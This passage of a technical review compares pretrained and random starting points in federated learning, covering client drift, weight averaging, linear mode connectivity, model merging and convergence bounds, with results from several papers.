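The paired method adds no work for the clients. The pairing was important. On CIFAR-10, with data split very unevenly among clients (α = 0.1), the paired method scored 80.5%, compared with 74.4% from random weights and 73.0% for an earlier method that trains a network to recognise which codes produced an image.

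Chen and colleagues also had the clients pretrain on their own images without labels, running 50 rounds of a federated self-supervised algorithm before 100 rounds of ordinary FedAvg with labels. This phase needs no outside data, but it increases the number of rounds by half, and the clients do all the extra work. The table shows the accuracy from each starting point with and without this phase, in a separate set of runs.

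| Start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with self-supervised phase | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet, with self-supervised phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.4 | 79.8 | 42.4 | 43.9 |
| Fractals | 79.9 | 82.2 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Real photographs | 87.9 | 88.0 | 50.3 | 50.6 |

On CIFAR-10, self-supervised training on the clients' images helped as much as pretraining on fractals, and combining them helped more than either alone, but neither came close to pretraining on real photographs. The gap was larger on the iNaturalist species data with 39 clients, where fractal pretraining reached 27.8% accuracy, about 19 points below ImageNet weights. Among the datasets for which Chen and colleagues report all three starting points, fractals beat real photographs only on the X-rays. They did not report results for self-supervised training on the X-rays, where it would have been most informative.

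The fractal method is specific to images. Self-supervised training is easier to apply to language, because predicting the next token needs no labels. Clients could train on their raw text for some rounds before tuning the model for a task.

### A start meta-learned for later federated tasks

A pretrained start can raise average accuracy while widening the differences in accuracy between clients. In *Rethinking the Starting Point*, Chu, Han and colleagues (2024) pretrained an image network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used it to start ten federated tasks drawn from the other 20, each with five classes and ten non-IID clients. Ordinary central pretraining raised mean accuracy from 75.3% to 81.3%, but also raised the variance between clients from 41.4 to 69.4 (a standard deviation of 6.4 points rising to 8.3). A client one standard deviation below the mean would still have improved,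 from about 69% to 73%, so the wider spread does not show that any client did worse than with random weights.

Chu and colleagues' method, CoPreFL, simulates the later federated task during pretraining. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well to new tasks.

1. The server sends the current model to 20 of the 100 pretraining clients. Each client sets aside 20% of its data as a query set.
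2. The clients train on the remaining 80%, and the server averages their models into a temporary one.
3. The server sends the temporary model back. Each client measures its loss on its query set and returns that loss and its gradient.
4. The server takes one gradient step on the temporary model to reduce γ × (sum of the query losses) + (1 − γ) × (variance of the query losses). The result starts the next round.

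The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between average performance and equal performance. An exact gradient would need a term that traces the effect of the starting weights through all the local training, so Chu and colleagues drop that term, as is common in meta-learning. Each round needs two exchanges with the clients, twice as many as in FedAvg. If the server has a little representative data, it can use that as the query set and avoid the second exchange.

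| Pretraining method | Mean accuracy (%) | Variance between clients |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 75.3 | 41.4 |
| Central | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| FedAvg across clients | 79.0 | 64.8 |
| CoPreFL across clients | 83.3 | 34.7 |
| CoPreFL with some server data | 86.6 | 31.6 |

CoPreFL also works on public data, which the server can divide among simulated clients. With ImageNet as the pretraining data, it reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for central pretraining, and cut the variance from 67.3 to 30.8. The advantage in accuracy is uncertain because mean accuracy varied by two or three points from task to task, but the reduction in variance is large.

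In the experiment closest to a bad fit, models were pretrained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then trained on sketches with federated learning. CoPreFL scored 66.8% and FedAvg pretraining 62.2%, but there was no random start for comparison, so it is unclear how well either pretrained model fitted the sketches. All these tests used the same image network, and CoPreFL assumes that clients with labelled data will help pretrain a model for tasks that may not be their own.

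### Federated pretraining from random weights

The most ambitious alternative is for organisations to pretrain a language model together from random weights. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated*, argue for this because most of the world's text belongs to organisations that will not share it. They built a system called Photon, whose clients are institutions with data-centre GPUs, and trained models with between 75 million and 7 billion weights. Clients took 500 local steps per round. Training the largest model took 21 rounds, with 4 of 64 clients taking part in each, and processed about 88 billion tokens in total.

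All the models above 125 million weights trained on IID data, namely random pieces of C4, a public collection of web text. The pooled model was better at 75 million weights, and the two were nearly identical at 1.3 billion. *Photon* (2024), a further paper on the system, reports these perplexities on C4, again with IID clients:

| Model size (weights) | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 20.1 | 23.2 |
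| 3 billion | 15.7 | 18.2 |
| 7 billion | 13.8 | 16.6 |

The explanation offered there is that averaging adds helpful noise to training. But anyone with all the data in one place could copy the federated procedure, so the result means that the pooled recipe was not the best available. The time savings also depend on the setting. Federated training of the 7-billion-weight model reached the pooled model's perplexity in 96 hours. The pooled run took 148 hours, but it spent 97 of them communicating over a slow 10-gigabit link. Federated training needed nearly twice the computing time, so it would probably have been slower inside a data centre.

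Sani and colleagues tried non-IID data only with their two smallest models. They gave clients text from different sources, such as Wikipedia, legal texts and medical papers, all taken from a public collection called The Pile. The clients' models differed widely at first, but the final perplexity was comparable to that of pooled training. In a similar test, *Photon* found that training behaved much as it did with IID data when every client took part in every round, and fluctuated more when only some clients took part in each round.

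These runs showed that the procedure works at billions of weights, but not that it produces a competitive model. Sani and colleagues' largest model scored 26.3% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. All the text was public, so the experiments could not test the main argument for the approach, that it can train on text nobody can pool.

Iacob and colleagues studied pretraining on non-IID data with models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Each client held one of 16 sources from The Pile or one of eight languages. In one version of their method, clients share only the body of the network and keep their own token embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. Clients can then use different vocabularies, which suits languages that a shared vocabulary serves badly. The shared body cannot generate text by itself, so the method adds a phase of pooled training on non-private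 data to produce a common table. This phase takes 15 to 19% of the total steps.

Their largest gains over pooled training, about 15 to 17% in average perplexity, come from comparisons in which every model discarded its embeddings before that last phase. When models kept their embeddings, the simplest version, which shares everything, had an average perplexity of 21.1 on The Pile, against 22.3 for the best pooled run, and 32.4 against 34.6 on the multilingual data. The multilingual gains were uneven too. Perplexity fell from 20.6 to 15.5 for Urdu and from 30.3 to 24.6 for Swahili, but rose from 31.7 to 39.0 for Serbian and from 25.2 to 39.6 for Italian.

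The clients described so far all had plenty of text. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with only 16 million weights across 800 clients, each holding at most 131,000 tokens from one of eight categories of The Pile. Pooled training on the same data reached a perplexity of 89, while 26 federated runs with different settings ended between 216 and 384. The paper has no runs with IID clients for comparison, so the gap could come from either the tiny datasets or the differences between clients. Still, this setup is closer to the position of many small organisations that cannot find a suitable model to download.

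The gap disappeared when Großer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The federated models scored 50.0 to 53.1, the pooled model 51.9, and models with no pretraining 50.9 to 52.6. Ranking the models by their perplexity on the GLUE text, without fine-tuning, gave almost the same order as the original test, with a rank correlation of 0.93. At least for models this small, a group that judges its federated pretraining only by later fine-tuning scores could miss a fourfold difference in perplexity.

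## Whether a pretrained start reduces client drift or makes averaging safer

Two teams reached different conclusions about why a pretrained start narrows the accuracy gap. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that pretraining reduces client drift, because the clients' updates point in more similar directions. Chen and colleagues concluded that the clients still drift, and that pretraining helps when the server averages their models. If only the averaging improves, each client's own model still performs poorly on the other clients' data, and the benefit depends on having enough models to average.

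### How similar the clients' updates are

Nguyen and colleagues used a measure called gradient diversity. Let Δ_i be the change in weights that client i sends back after a round, and let ‖Δ_i‖ be its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then

gradient diversity = (‖Δ₁‖² + … + ‖Δ_m‖²) / ‖Δ₁ + … + Δ_m‖²

When two clients' updates both have length 1, the numerator is 2. If the updates are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum is also 2, by Pythagoras, so the diversity is 1. If they are identical, their sum has length 2 and squared length 4, so the diversity is 1/2. If they point in opposite directions, their sum is zero and the diversity is infinite. The diversity of m identical updates is 1/m, so it makes sense to compare only rounds with the same number of clients.

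Nguyen and colleagues tracked this measure while training ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with FedAdam. The clients' updates were almost perpendicular when training started from random weights, and their diversity was significantly lower when it started from ImageNet weights. Early in training, the pretrained start also had a higher cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. This is weaker evidence about drift because the figure's caption describes it as the similarity between clients, but the text describes it as the similarity between successive server updates.

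Gradient diversity is a limited measure of drift because it ignores the length of the updates and depends on how far the model still has to move. If every client moved twice as far in the same direction, the value would not change. To see the effect of distance, consider the one-weight example from the first section, where one client trains to w = 0 and the other to w = 4. If the round starts at w = 100, their updates are −100 and −96, and the diversity is 0.50. If it starts at w = 3, the updates are −3 and +1, and the diversity is 10/4 = 2.5. The clients and their average end at the same weights in both cases. The diversity differs because the updates point the same way when the round starts far from both clients' final weights, but can point in opposite directions when it starts close to them.

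By this logic, a better start should raise the diversity. Nguyen and colleagues' pretrained model started closer to its final weights than the randomly initialized one did, yet its diversity was lower. This makes their result more persuasive than the measure alone would suggest.

### Splitting a round into local training and averaging

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy instead of direction. Let A(w) be the accuracy of a model w on a test set that covers all the clients' classes, x_t the shared model at the start of a round, y_i the model that client i has after local training, and p_i that client's share of the data. The clients' average accuracy is

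Ā = p₁A(y₁) + … + p_mA(y_m)

and the change in the shared model's accuracy over the round splits into two parts:

A(x_{t+1}) − A(x_t) = [Ā − A(x_t)] + [A(x_{t+1}) − Ā]

The first bracket is the effect of local training, and the second is the effect of averaging. Suppose the shared model scores 80%, and the models of two equally weighted clients score 60% and 70% after local training. Their mean score is 65%, so the local part is −15 points. If the average of the two models scores 82%, the averaging part is +17 points, and the round gains 2 points overall.

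On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the local part was clearly negative for both random and pretrained starts. The averaging part was larger for the pretrained start, especially in the early rounds. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on the iNaturalist split with 136 clients, on Cityscapes, and in their two language tasks. Pretraining on fractals also made averaging more stable without reducing the drift.

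A negative local part is a sign of forgetting, but it doesn't measure how far the weights moved. A client whose photographs are mostly of ships can lose a lot of accuracy on the shared test set just by predicting "ship" more often, which may take only a small change in the output layer.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the clients' shares of the data are the best weights for averaging their models. After each round, they searched for the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that gave the averaged model the highest accuracy, and sent that model to the clients for the next round. They searched by gradient descent from several starting points and used the test set itself, so the resulting accuracies are too optimistic and the experiment is useful only for comparing pretrained and random starts. The searched weights beat the ordinary ones with both starts, but by much less when the run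 began from a pretrained model.

They also drew 300 random sets of averaging weights and computed the test loss of each resulting model. The losses covered a narrower range with the pretrained start, so the server's choice of average mattered less.

Their last piece of evidence is a pair of loss-surface plots for CIFAR-10. They ran FedAvg several times from the same starting weights, once with IID clients and the other times with different degrees of label skew, and projected the final shared models onto a map of the loss over all the training data. From pretrained weights, the final models all lay in one basin with a low loss. From random weights, they lay in isolated basins, many of them poor. The map is two-dimensional, so it leaves out most of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The plots also compare the final models of separate runs, whereas the server averages models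 from different clients within one run. The 300 random averages test the effect of that averaging more directly.

### Can both findings hold?

The two experiments used the same dataset but differed in almost everything else.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-20 |
| Clients | 50 or 100 (the paper gives both) | 10 |
| Label skew (α, smaller is more uneven) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
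| Local epochs per round | 1 | 5 |
| Images each client processes per round | about 500 to 1,000 | about 25,000 |
| Method | FedAdam | FedAvg |
| Measure | Direction of updates | Accuracy before and after averaging |

The most important difference is probably the amount of local work. Chen and colleagues' clients processed at least 25 times as many images between averages, which gave their models far more opportunity to forget classes missing from their data. But Nguyen and colleagues' clients had more one-sided data, which also encourages forgetting. The networks differ in size too, since ResNet-18 has about 40 times as many weights as ResNet-20 despite the similar name.

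Even without these differences, the findings are compatible because the two measures capture different things. Suppose that each of ten clients sends an update made of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 2 that is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other clients' private parts. The gradient diversity is then (1 + 4)/(10 + 4) = 0.36. Without the shared part it would be 1, so by this measure the clients look well aligned. Yet four fifths of each update's squared length is private, and each local model ends up well away from the average of the ten. When the server averages the updates, the shared part keeps its full length, while the private parts largely cancel and leave a remainder of length 2/√10 = 0.63.

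In such a run, local training could lower accuracy and averaging could more than restore it, as Chen and colleagues saw. Pretraining would add a shared direction without removing the private ones. This reconciliation is a conjecture, since neither team reported the other's measure. It implies that averaging protects less when few clients take part, because with two clients the private remainder would be 1.41, longer than the shared part.

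It also takes for granted that a model halfway between two good models is itself good. For neural networks that is often false.

### Why independently trained networks average badly

The standard test is to move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and check the error along the way. For networks with weights W₁ and W₂ and error rate E, the error barrier is

max over α from 0 to 1 of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂), minus the mean of E(W₁) and E(W₂)

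This definition comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero, which in practice meant below two percentage points. The worst point tends to be near the middle, according to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), and FedAvg puts the shared model exactly in the middle when two clients have equal amounts of data.

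Barriers arise partly because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. For example, suppose a network with one input x and two hidden units outputs max(0, b₁x) + max(0, b₂x). With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, it computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the two values reverses the order of the units but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives b₁ = b₂ = 0, so the output is zero for every x. A layer of ten hidden units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and nothing in separate training makes two networks arrive at the same one.

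The same holds in a language model. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) randomly reordered the 8,960 hidden units in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The layer's output stayed the same up to rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002.

Researchers have tried to remove barriers by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Kiss and colleagues recount that the first successes needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, large barriers remained after reordering in ResNet-20 at both normal and double width. Transformers have symmetries besides the order of units, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses them to reduce the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity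 and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies learned alignments of this kind, including rotations, to independently trained, publicly released language models.

Clients in federated learning never face this problem in its pure form, because they all start each round from the same weights in the same order. But a common start is not always enough. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of each randomly initialised image network they tested, and trained both to the end on the same data with the examples in different random orders. When they interpolated between the weights of the two trained copies, the error rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, where it rose by less than a percentage point. McMahan and colleagues' early success with averaging also came from small digit networks, so it was probably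 a favourable case.

The result changed when Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while before copying it and letting the copies finish separately. On CIFAR-10, copies of ResNet-20 remained linearly connected if they separated after 3% of training. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 needed 20%. Copies that separate later have less time to move apart, but this did not explain the result for the CIFAR-10 networks, because giving every copy the full training time after the split made no difference.

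Federated training from random weights can still work because the server returns the clients to a single model after every round, long before any of them finishes training. Averaging should be most vulnerable in the first rounds, before the shared model reaches the point after which its copies stay connected. A pretrained network may already be past that point when the first round starts, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that pretraining adds most to the averaging step in the early rounds. This explanation is an inference, because Frankle and colleagues trained all their copies on the same data, while federated clients train on different data.

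### Copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned two copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet on each of several tasks and trained two more copies from random weights. They generally found no barrier between the fine-tuned copies, and some models on the line between them were slightly better than either copy. They found clear barriers between the copies trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights.

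The weights of two fine-tuned copies were also closer together than those of two copies trained from scratch. The distance was 193 for the fine-tuned copies against 815 on ordinary photographs, and 200 against 255 on chest X-rays. Even on the X-rays, there was no barrier between the fine-tuned copies. Copies may therefore average well even where pretrained weights help little, as in Chen and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

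Neyshabur and colleagues also formally defined a basin as a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, that meets two conditions. The loss at a random point in the region must differ from the region's mean loss by at most a small ε on average. Just outside the region, the loss must on average be at least 2ε above that mean, whether one leaves in a random direction or along a line through two of the region's points. For the photographs, with error rate as the loss, the two fine-tuned copies lay in a basin with a mean error of 21.1% and an ε of 0.38 percentage points. No pair trained from scratch shared a basin for any reasonable ε.

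If all the clients' models lie in one such basin, any weighted average of them does too, and its loss should be close to theirs. Neyshabur and colleagues mentioned this as a possible use of their results in parallel training. A shared basin would explain the narrow range of losses that Chen and colleagues found among their 300 random averages.

### Text classifiers that split into separate basins

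The evidence for a single basin came from image networks, and it does not carry over fully to language. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied many copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same text-classification data. Only the random seed differed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Some pairs of copies had large barriers between them.

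On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the copies fell into two groups, and only copies in the same group were linearly connected. On unusual sentences, one group relied on shared words, while the other paid attention to syntax. A model that only looks for shared words will wrongly answer that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". Juneja and colleagues also found groups that generalised differently on a paraphrase task. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, outlying copies were extremely rare.

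Reordering does not seem to explain these barriers, because an alignment method that Juneja and colleagues applied to the copies left the units in their existing order. They concluded that a pretrained model may bias fine-tuning toward a small set of basins rather than a single one. They suggested that this could explain why averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models had worked well for image classifiers and less well for text classifiers.

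Federated clients could suffer from the same split, and more severely, because they train on different data, not just the same data in a different order. Two features of federated training reduce this risk. The server sends every client the same output layer, which removes one of the two differences between Juneja and colleagues' copies. It also averages the models repeatedly, which can interrupt the split because the groups separated gradually. Copies well inside one group moved further from the other as fine-tuning continued, although copies near the boundary sometimes crossed over. The risk should therefore be greatest with long local training and few rounds.

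Ordinary federated runs on text have not shown a large penalty. In Weller and colleagues' news-classification experiment, a pretrained start left only a small gap between IID and non-IID clients. But Juneja and colleagues' copies performed similarly on ordinary test data and differently on sentences written to catch shortcuts. A federated text classifier could therefore score well on average and still rely on a shortcut that some clients' models had avoided.

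### Tests on large language models

Work on merging language models usually assumes that the models started from the same checkpoint. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the success of merging to the closeness of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. If the loss has curvature at most L everywhere and two models are a distance d apart, the loss midway between them exceeds the mean of their losses by at most Ld²/8, so halving the distance cuts this bound to a quarter.

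Wang's measurements on released models fit this account. He compared base models with versions their developers had trained further, moved the layer weights in steps from one to the other, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. The table gives the change in weights as a fraction of the size of the original weights.

| Base model and later version | Relative change in weights | Largest rise in loss along the path |
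|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.006 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.015 | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.045 | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.156 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, further pretrained on code or mathematics | 0.30 or more | 6.7 to 7.8 |

A rise of 2.7 in loss multiplies the perplexity by about 15, and a rise of 6.7 or more multiplies it by at least 800. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damage was concentrated in the last layer, with a smaller barrier in the first and almost none in between. The code and mathematics models had barriers even though they began from the same Qwen weights as the instruction-tuned version, which had none. A shared checkpoint was therefore not sufficient, because the barrier depended on how far training had moved the model from it.

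These paths connect a base model to its own instruction-tuned version, whereas a federated server averages client models that have each moved away from a shared starting model in a different direction. The loss was also measured on Wikipedia text, which is a poor guide to the tasks the developers tuned the models for. In the models without a barrier, the loss on this text fell steadily from the instruction-tuned end to the base end. A barrier on the tuning tasks could have gone unnoticed.

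Zou, Shisher and colleagues (2026) came closer to the federated case in *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on commonsense-reasoning questions, with a different dataset for each client. They also had each client train its own model without communicating. They then mixed the federated model with each client's own model in proportions from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and measured accuracy on that client's task.

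For nearly all clients, accuracy peaked at an intermediate mixture and fell on either side, so the best blend beat both the federated model and the client's own. There was no sign of a barrier, even though the clients had different datasets. But the federated model is already an average of many clients' updates, so this is an easier test than averaging two clients' separately trained models. When Zou and colleagues calculated the mixing proportions by formula instead of by search, the blended models averaged 74.2% accuracy, against about 72% for either model alone. As federated training went from 50 rounds to 150 and then 300, the best mixture for nearly all clients shifted towards the federated model.

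## What convergence theory explains and what it leaves out

A convergence bound is a proved limit on how far a training method can still be from a solution after a given amount of work. It gives a formula for how the benefit of a pretrained start should change with the number of rounds, clients or local steps, which experiments on drift and averaging leave open. Nguyen and colleagues used the standard bound for FedAvg to explain part of that benefit, but some of their measurements did not fit the bound.

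### The FedAvg bound

Their bound simplifies a theorem from *SCAFFOLD* (2019), which also proposes a correction for client drift. Let f* be the lowest value that the average loss f can reach, and let F = f(x₀) − f* be the loss gap of the starting model x₀. The heterogeneity ζ is the typical size of the difference between one client's gradient and the average gradient. For R rounds of K local steps, with m clients that all take part in every round,

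E‖∇f(x̄)‖² ≤ O( √F / √(RKm) + (Fζ)^(2/3) / R^(2/3) )

The left side is the expected squared length of the gradient at x̄, a model drawn at random from those the server produced during the run. It is zero where the loss is flat, so a small value means training has almost finished. The O notation omits constant factors.

Both terms come from a trade-off over step size. Let γ be K times the clients' learning rate, which is roughly how far a client can move in one round. Up to constant factors, the squared gradient is at most

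F/(γR) + γLσ²/(Km) + γ²L²ζ²

Here L is the smoothness constant, a cap on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, and σ is the size of the random noise in the clients' batches. If γ is small, the model has too few rounds to cover the distance, and F/(γR) is large. If γ is large, the noise and drift terms are large. Choosing γ to balance distance against noise gives σ√(LF)/√(RKm), and choosing it to balance distance against drift gives (LFζ)^(2/3)/R^(2/3). Nguyen and colleagues leave out L and σ, along with a term of order LF/R that matters less in long runs.

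In the simplified bound, F and R appear only as the ratio F/R, so reducing the loss gap F to an eighth improves the guarantee as much as running eight times as many rounds. Unlike the error in the two-client example, the drift term goes to zero as R grows, because the analysis uses a smaller client learning rate for longer runs.

### The limit on local steps

More local steps make the noise term smaller but leave the drift term as it was. Extra steps are therefore worth taking only until the two are equal, which requires

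(Fζ)^(2/3) / R^(2/3) ≤ F^(1/2) / (RKm)^(1/2)

Collecting K on the left gives K^(1/2) ≤ R^(1/6) / (F^(1/6) ζ^(2/3) m^(1/2)), and squaring both sides gives

K ≤ O( R^(1/3) / (F^(1/3) ζ^(4/3) m) )

Suppose the loss gap F is 2.4 from random weights and 0.3 from pretrained ones. The limit on K, the number of local steps, is inversely proportional to the cube root of F, so this eightfold drop doubles it, say from 20 steps to 40. At 40 steps, the noise and drift terms are both a quarter of what they were. Doubling the limit from random weights would take eight times as many rounds. Halving ζ, which measures how much the clients' gradients differ, would raise the limit by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. Doubling the number of clients would halve the limit, because averaging over more clients already removes more of the noise.

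Because its constants are unknown, the formula can be used to compare situations but not to calculate how many steps to use. The comparison fit one experiment, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more and more local epochs. Final accuracy fell when they started from random weights but held steady when they started from pretrained ones.

### Pretrained models that start with a higher loss

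Both starts have the same lowest reachable loss f*, since they use the same network and client data. A pretrained start therefore has a smaller F only if its initial loss is lower. Nguyen and colleagues measured the initial loss of two image networks on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided by writer. The last column is the loss of a model that gives every class the same probability, which is the natural logarithm of the number of classes.

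| Network and dataset | Pretrained start | Random start | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 2.30 |
| SqueezeNet, FEMNIST | 3.99 | 4.31 | 4.13 |
| ResNet-18, FEMNIST | 6.58 | 4.17 | 4.13 |

In two of the four cases, the pretrained model trained faster even though it started with the higher loss and so had the weaker guarantee under the bound. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that the loss gap does not fully explain their results and suggested that the theory of local training may need rethinking.

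The best-known counterexample, SqueezeNet on CIFAR-10, is weaker than it looks. An untrained network has no information about the labels, so its loss on ten equally common classes should be about 2.30 or higher. The randomly initialized models had losses of 1.90 and 1.11, which suggests that the loss was recorded after some training. ResNet-18 on FEMNIST is a more reliable counterexample because its loss from random weights was 4.17, almost exactly what is expected of an untrained network.

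The pretrained ResNet-18 had an initial loss of 6.58 there, much worse than giving every class equal probability, so it must have been giving confident wrong answers. A likely cause is the new output layer, which has random weights but receives strong signals from the pretrained layers beneath it. A few training steps could correct that, and the initial loss would then be a poor measure of how much useful structure the network already has.

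Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also object that the FedAvg bound concerns only the training loss. A smaller loss gap can therefore explain faster training, but not the higher final test accuracy that a pretrained start gives.

### Curvature at the start

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves at the starting weights. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by this eigenvalue, so a smaller eigenvalue allows larger steps.

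Curvature enters the bound through L. With the constants restored, L and F always appear multiplied together, so the limit on the number of local steps, K, is proportional to 1/(LF)^(1/3). The last column of the table gives the resulting estimate of how much the lower curvature alone would raise this limit.

| Dataset | Pretrained start | Random start | Ratio | Rise in the limit on K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
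| CIFAR-10 | 662 | 4,843 | 7.3 | 94% |
| FEMNIST | 26 | 356 | 13.5 | 138% |
| Stack Overflow | 151 | 185 | 1.2 | 7% |
| Reddit | 647 | 1,310 | 2.0 | 26% |

Pretraining lowered the initial curvature on all four datasets, and by a large factor on the two image datasets. The other two, posts from the programming site Stack Overflow and Reddit comments, were used for next-word prediction. The reduction was small on Stack Overflow, where the model was DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the language model GPT-2. Pretraining still raised accuracy there, so something other than initial curvature must account for most of that gain.

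An eigenvalue at the starting weights is also a weak substitute for L. Both L and ζ are worst-case constants that have to hold wherever the run may go, so only F depends on the starting model. If pretraining places the model in a region where the clients' gradients agree more closely, as Nguyen and colleagues' measurements of client updates suggest, this bound does not reflect the improvement.

### Aligned and misaligned filters

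Jhunjhunwala and colleagues proved a bound on test error that explicitly depends on the starting weights, but they had to simplify both the data and the network.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two patches in random order. One patch is yμ, where μ is a fixed signal vector, and the other is random noise perpendicular to μ. Each example is like a simplified photograph in which the foreground shows the class and the background is irrelevant. The network has one group of filters for each label. Each filter is a weight vector, and its output for a patch is the dot product of the two if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network predicts the label whose group has the higher average output.

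A filter in the group for label j is *aligned* at the start if its dot product with jμ is zero or more, and *misaligned* otherwise. In the +1 group, aligned filters respond to μ, while misaligned ones respond to −μ, the signal of the opposite class. A filter with random weights is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

Misaligned filters are the ones that suffer when clients hold different labels. Consider one in the +1 group whose dot product with μ is slightly negative:

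1. Examples labelled +1 contain μ, on which the filter's output is zero, so they teach it nothing about the signal.
2. Examples labelled −1 contain −μ. The filter responds and adds to the wrong group's score, so gradient descent pushes its weights towards μ.
3. Once the dot product with μ turns positive, the signal in the −1 examples no longer moves the filter, and only +1 examples can push it further.

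A client with both labels therefore corrects the filter and keeps training it. A client with only −1 examples corrects it and then stops making progress, and a client with only +1 examples never corrects it. An aligned filter avoids this problem because it learns from the +1 examples starting at the first step, whichever clients hold them.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues measure the mixture of labels by counting the examples of the rarer label at each client, adding up these counts and dividing by the total number of examples. The result, h, falls as heterogeneity rises, from 1/2 for IID clients to 0 when every client has only one label. With τ local steps per round, the signal that a filter learns early in training grows in proportion to τ if the filter is aligned and to 1 + h(τ − 1) if it is misaligned. Every filter also memorises noise at a rate proportional to τ. The ratio of signal to noise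 in a misaligned filter is therefore h + (1 − h)/τ times the ratio in an aligned filter.

Let a be the share of filters that start aligned, taken to be the same in both groups. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the theorem gives

test error ≤ exp(−c g²), where g = a + (1 − a)(h + (1 − h)/τ)

If the signal is too weak, the test error is at least 10% regardless of the initial weights. The constant c depends on the number of examples n, the patch length d, and the signal-to-noise ratio SNR. The paper gives c as (n/d)·SNR⁴, but nd·SNR⁴ fits the theorem's condition on signal strength better. The discrepancy does not affect g.

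When half the filters are aligned (a = 1/2), with h = 0 and τ = 100, g = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. When all are aligned, g = 1. The exponent contains g², so it is about a quarter as large when only half are aligned. The table shows the resulting error bounds, with c set so that the bound for a fully aligned network is 1%.

| Aligned share a | h | Local steps τ | g | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
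| 1 | any | any | 1 | 1% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 (IID) | 100 | 0.753 | 7% |
| 1/2 | 0 (one label each) | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 10 | 0.550 | 25% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 100 | 0.505 | 31% |

Heterogeneity affects the bound only when clients take more than one local step and some filters start misaligned. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also proved that FedAvg can drive the training loss as low as desired, in a number of rounds that does not depend on h. In this model, then, heterogeneity harms predictions on new examples while the clients still fit their training data.

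A further result is that pretraining the network for long enough on data of the same form with signal μ_pre aligns all its filters with μ_pre. If the clients' signal μ is close to μ_pre, the filters are aligned with μ too, and heterogeneity should do no harm. This argument does not cover signals that differ greatly. In the extreme case of μ = −μ_pre, every filter could start misaligned, and g would be 0.01 for one-label clients with 100 local steps, far below the 0.505 expected from random weights. A poorly matched pretrained model would then be worse than no pretraining. However, the theorem assumes small random starting weights, so applying it to pretrained weights goes beyond what it proves.

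### Tests on synthetic data and on ResNet-18

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues first checked the theory on data generated from their own model, with 20 examples, two clients and ten filters per label. They trained until the training loss fell to 0.1. Test error rose with the number of misaligned filters, much faster when each client had only one label than when the clients' data was IID. Test error also rose with the number of local steps and with heterogeneity when half the filters were misaligned, but it stayed flat in both tests when all the filters were aligned.

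They then trained ResNet-18 across 20 clients on real photographs. A deep network has no known signal vector, so they needed another way to measure alignment. They compared the signs of each filter's outputs at the start and end of training, and counted the filter as misaligned if the signs disagreed on most of a batch. As before, a smaller α means more uneven label mixes.

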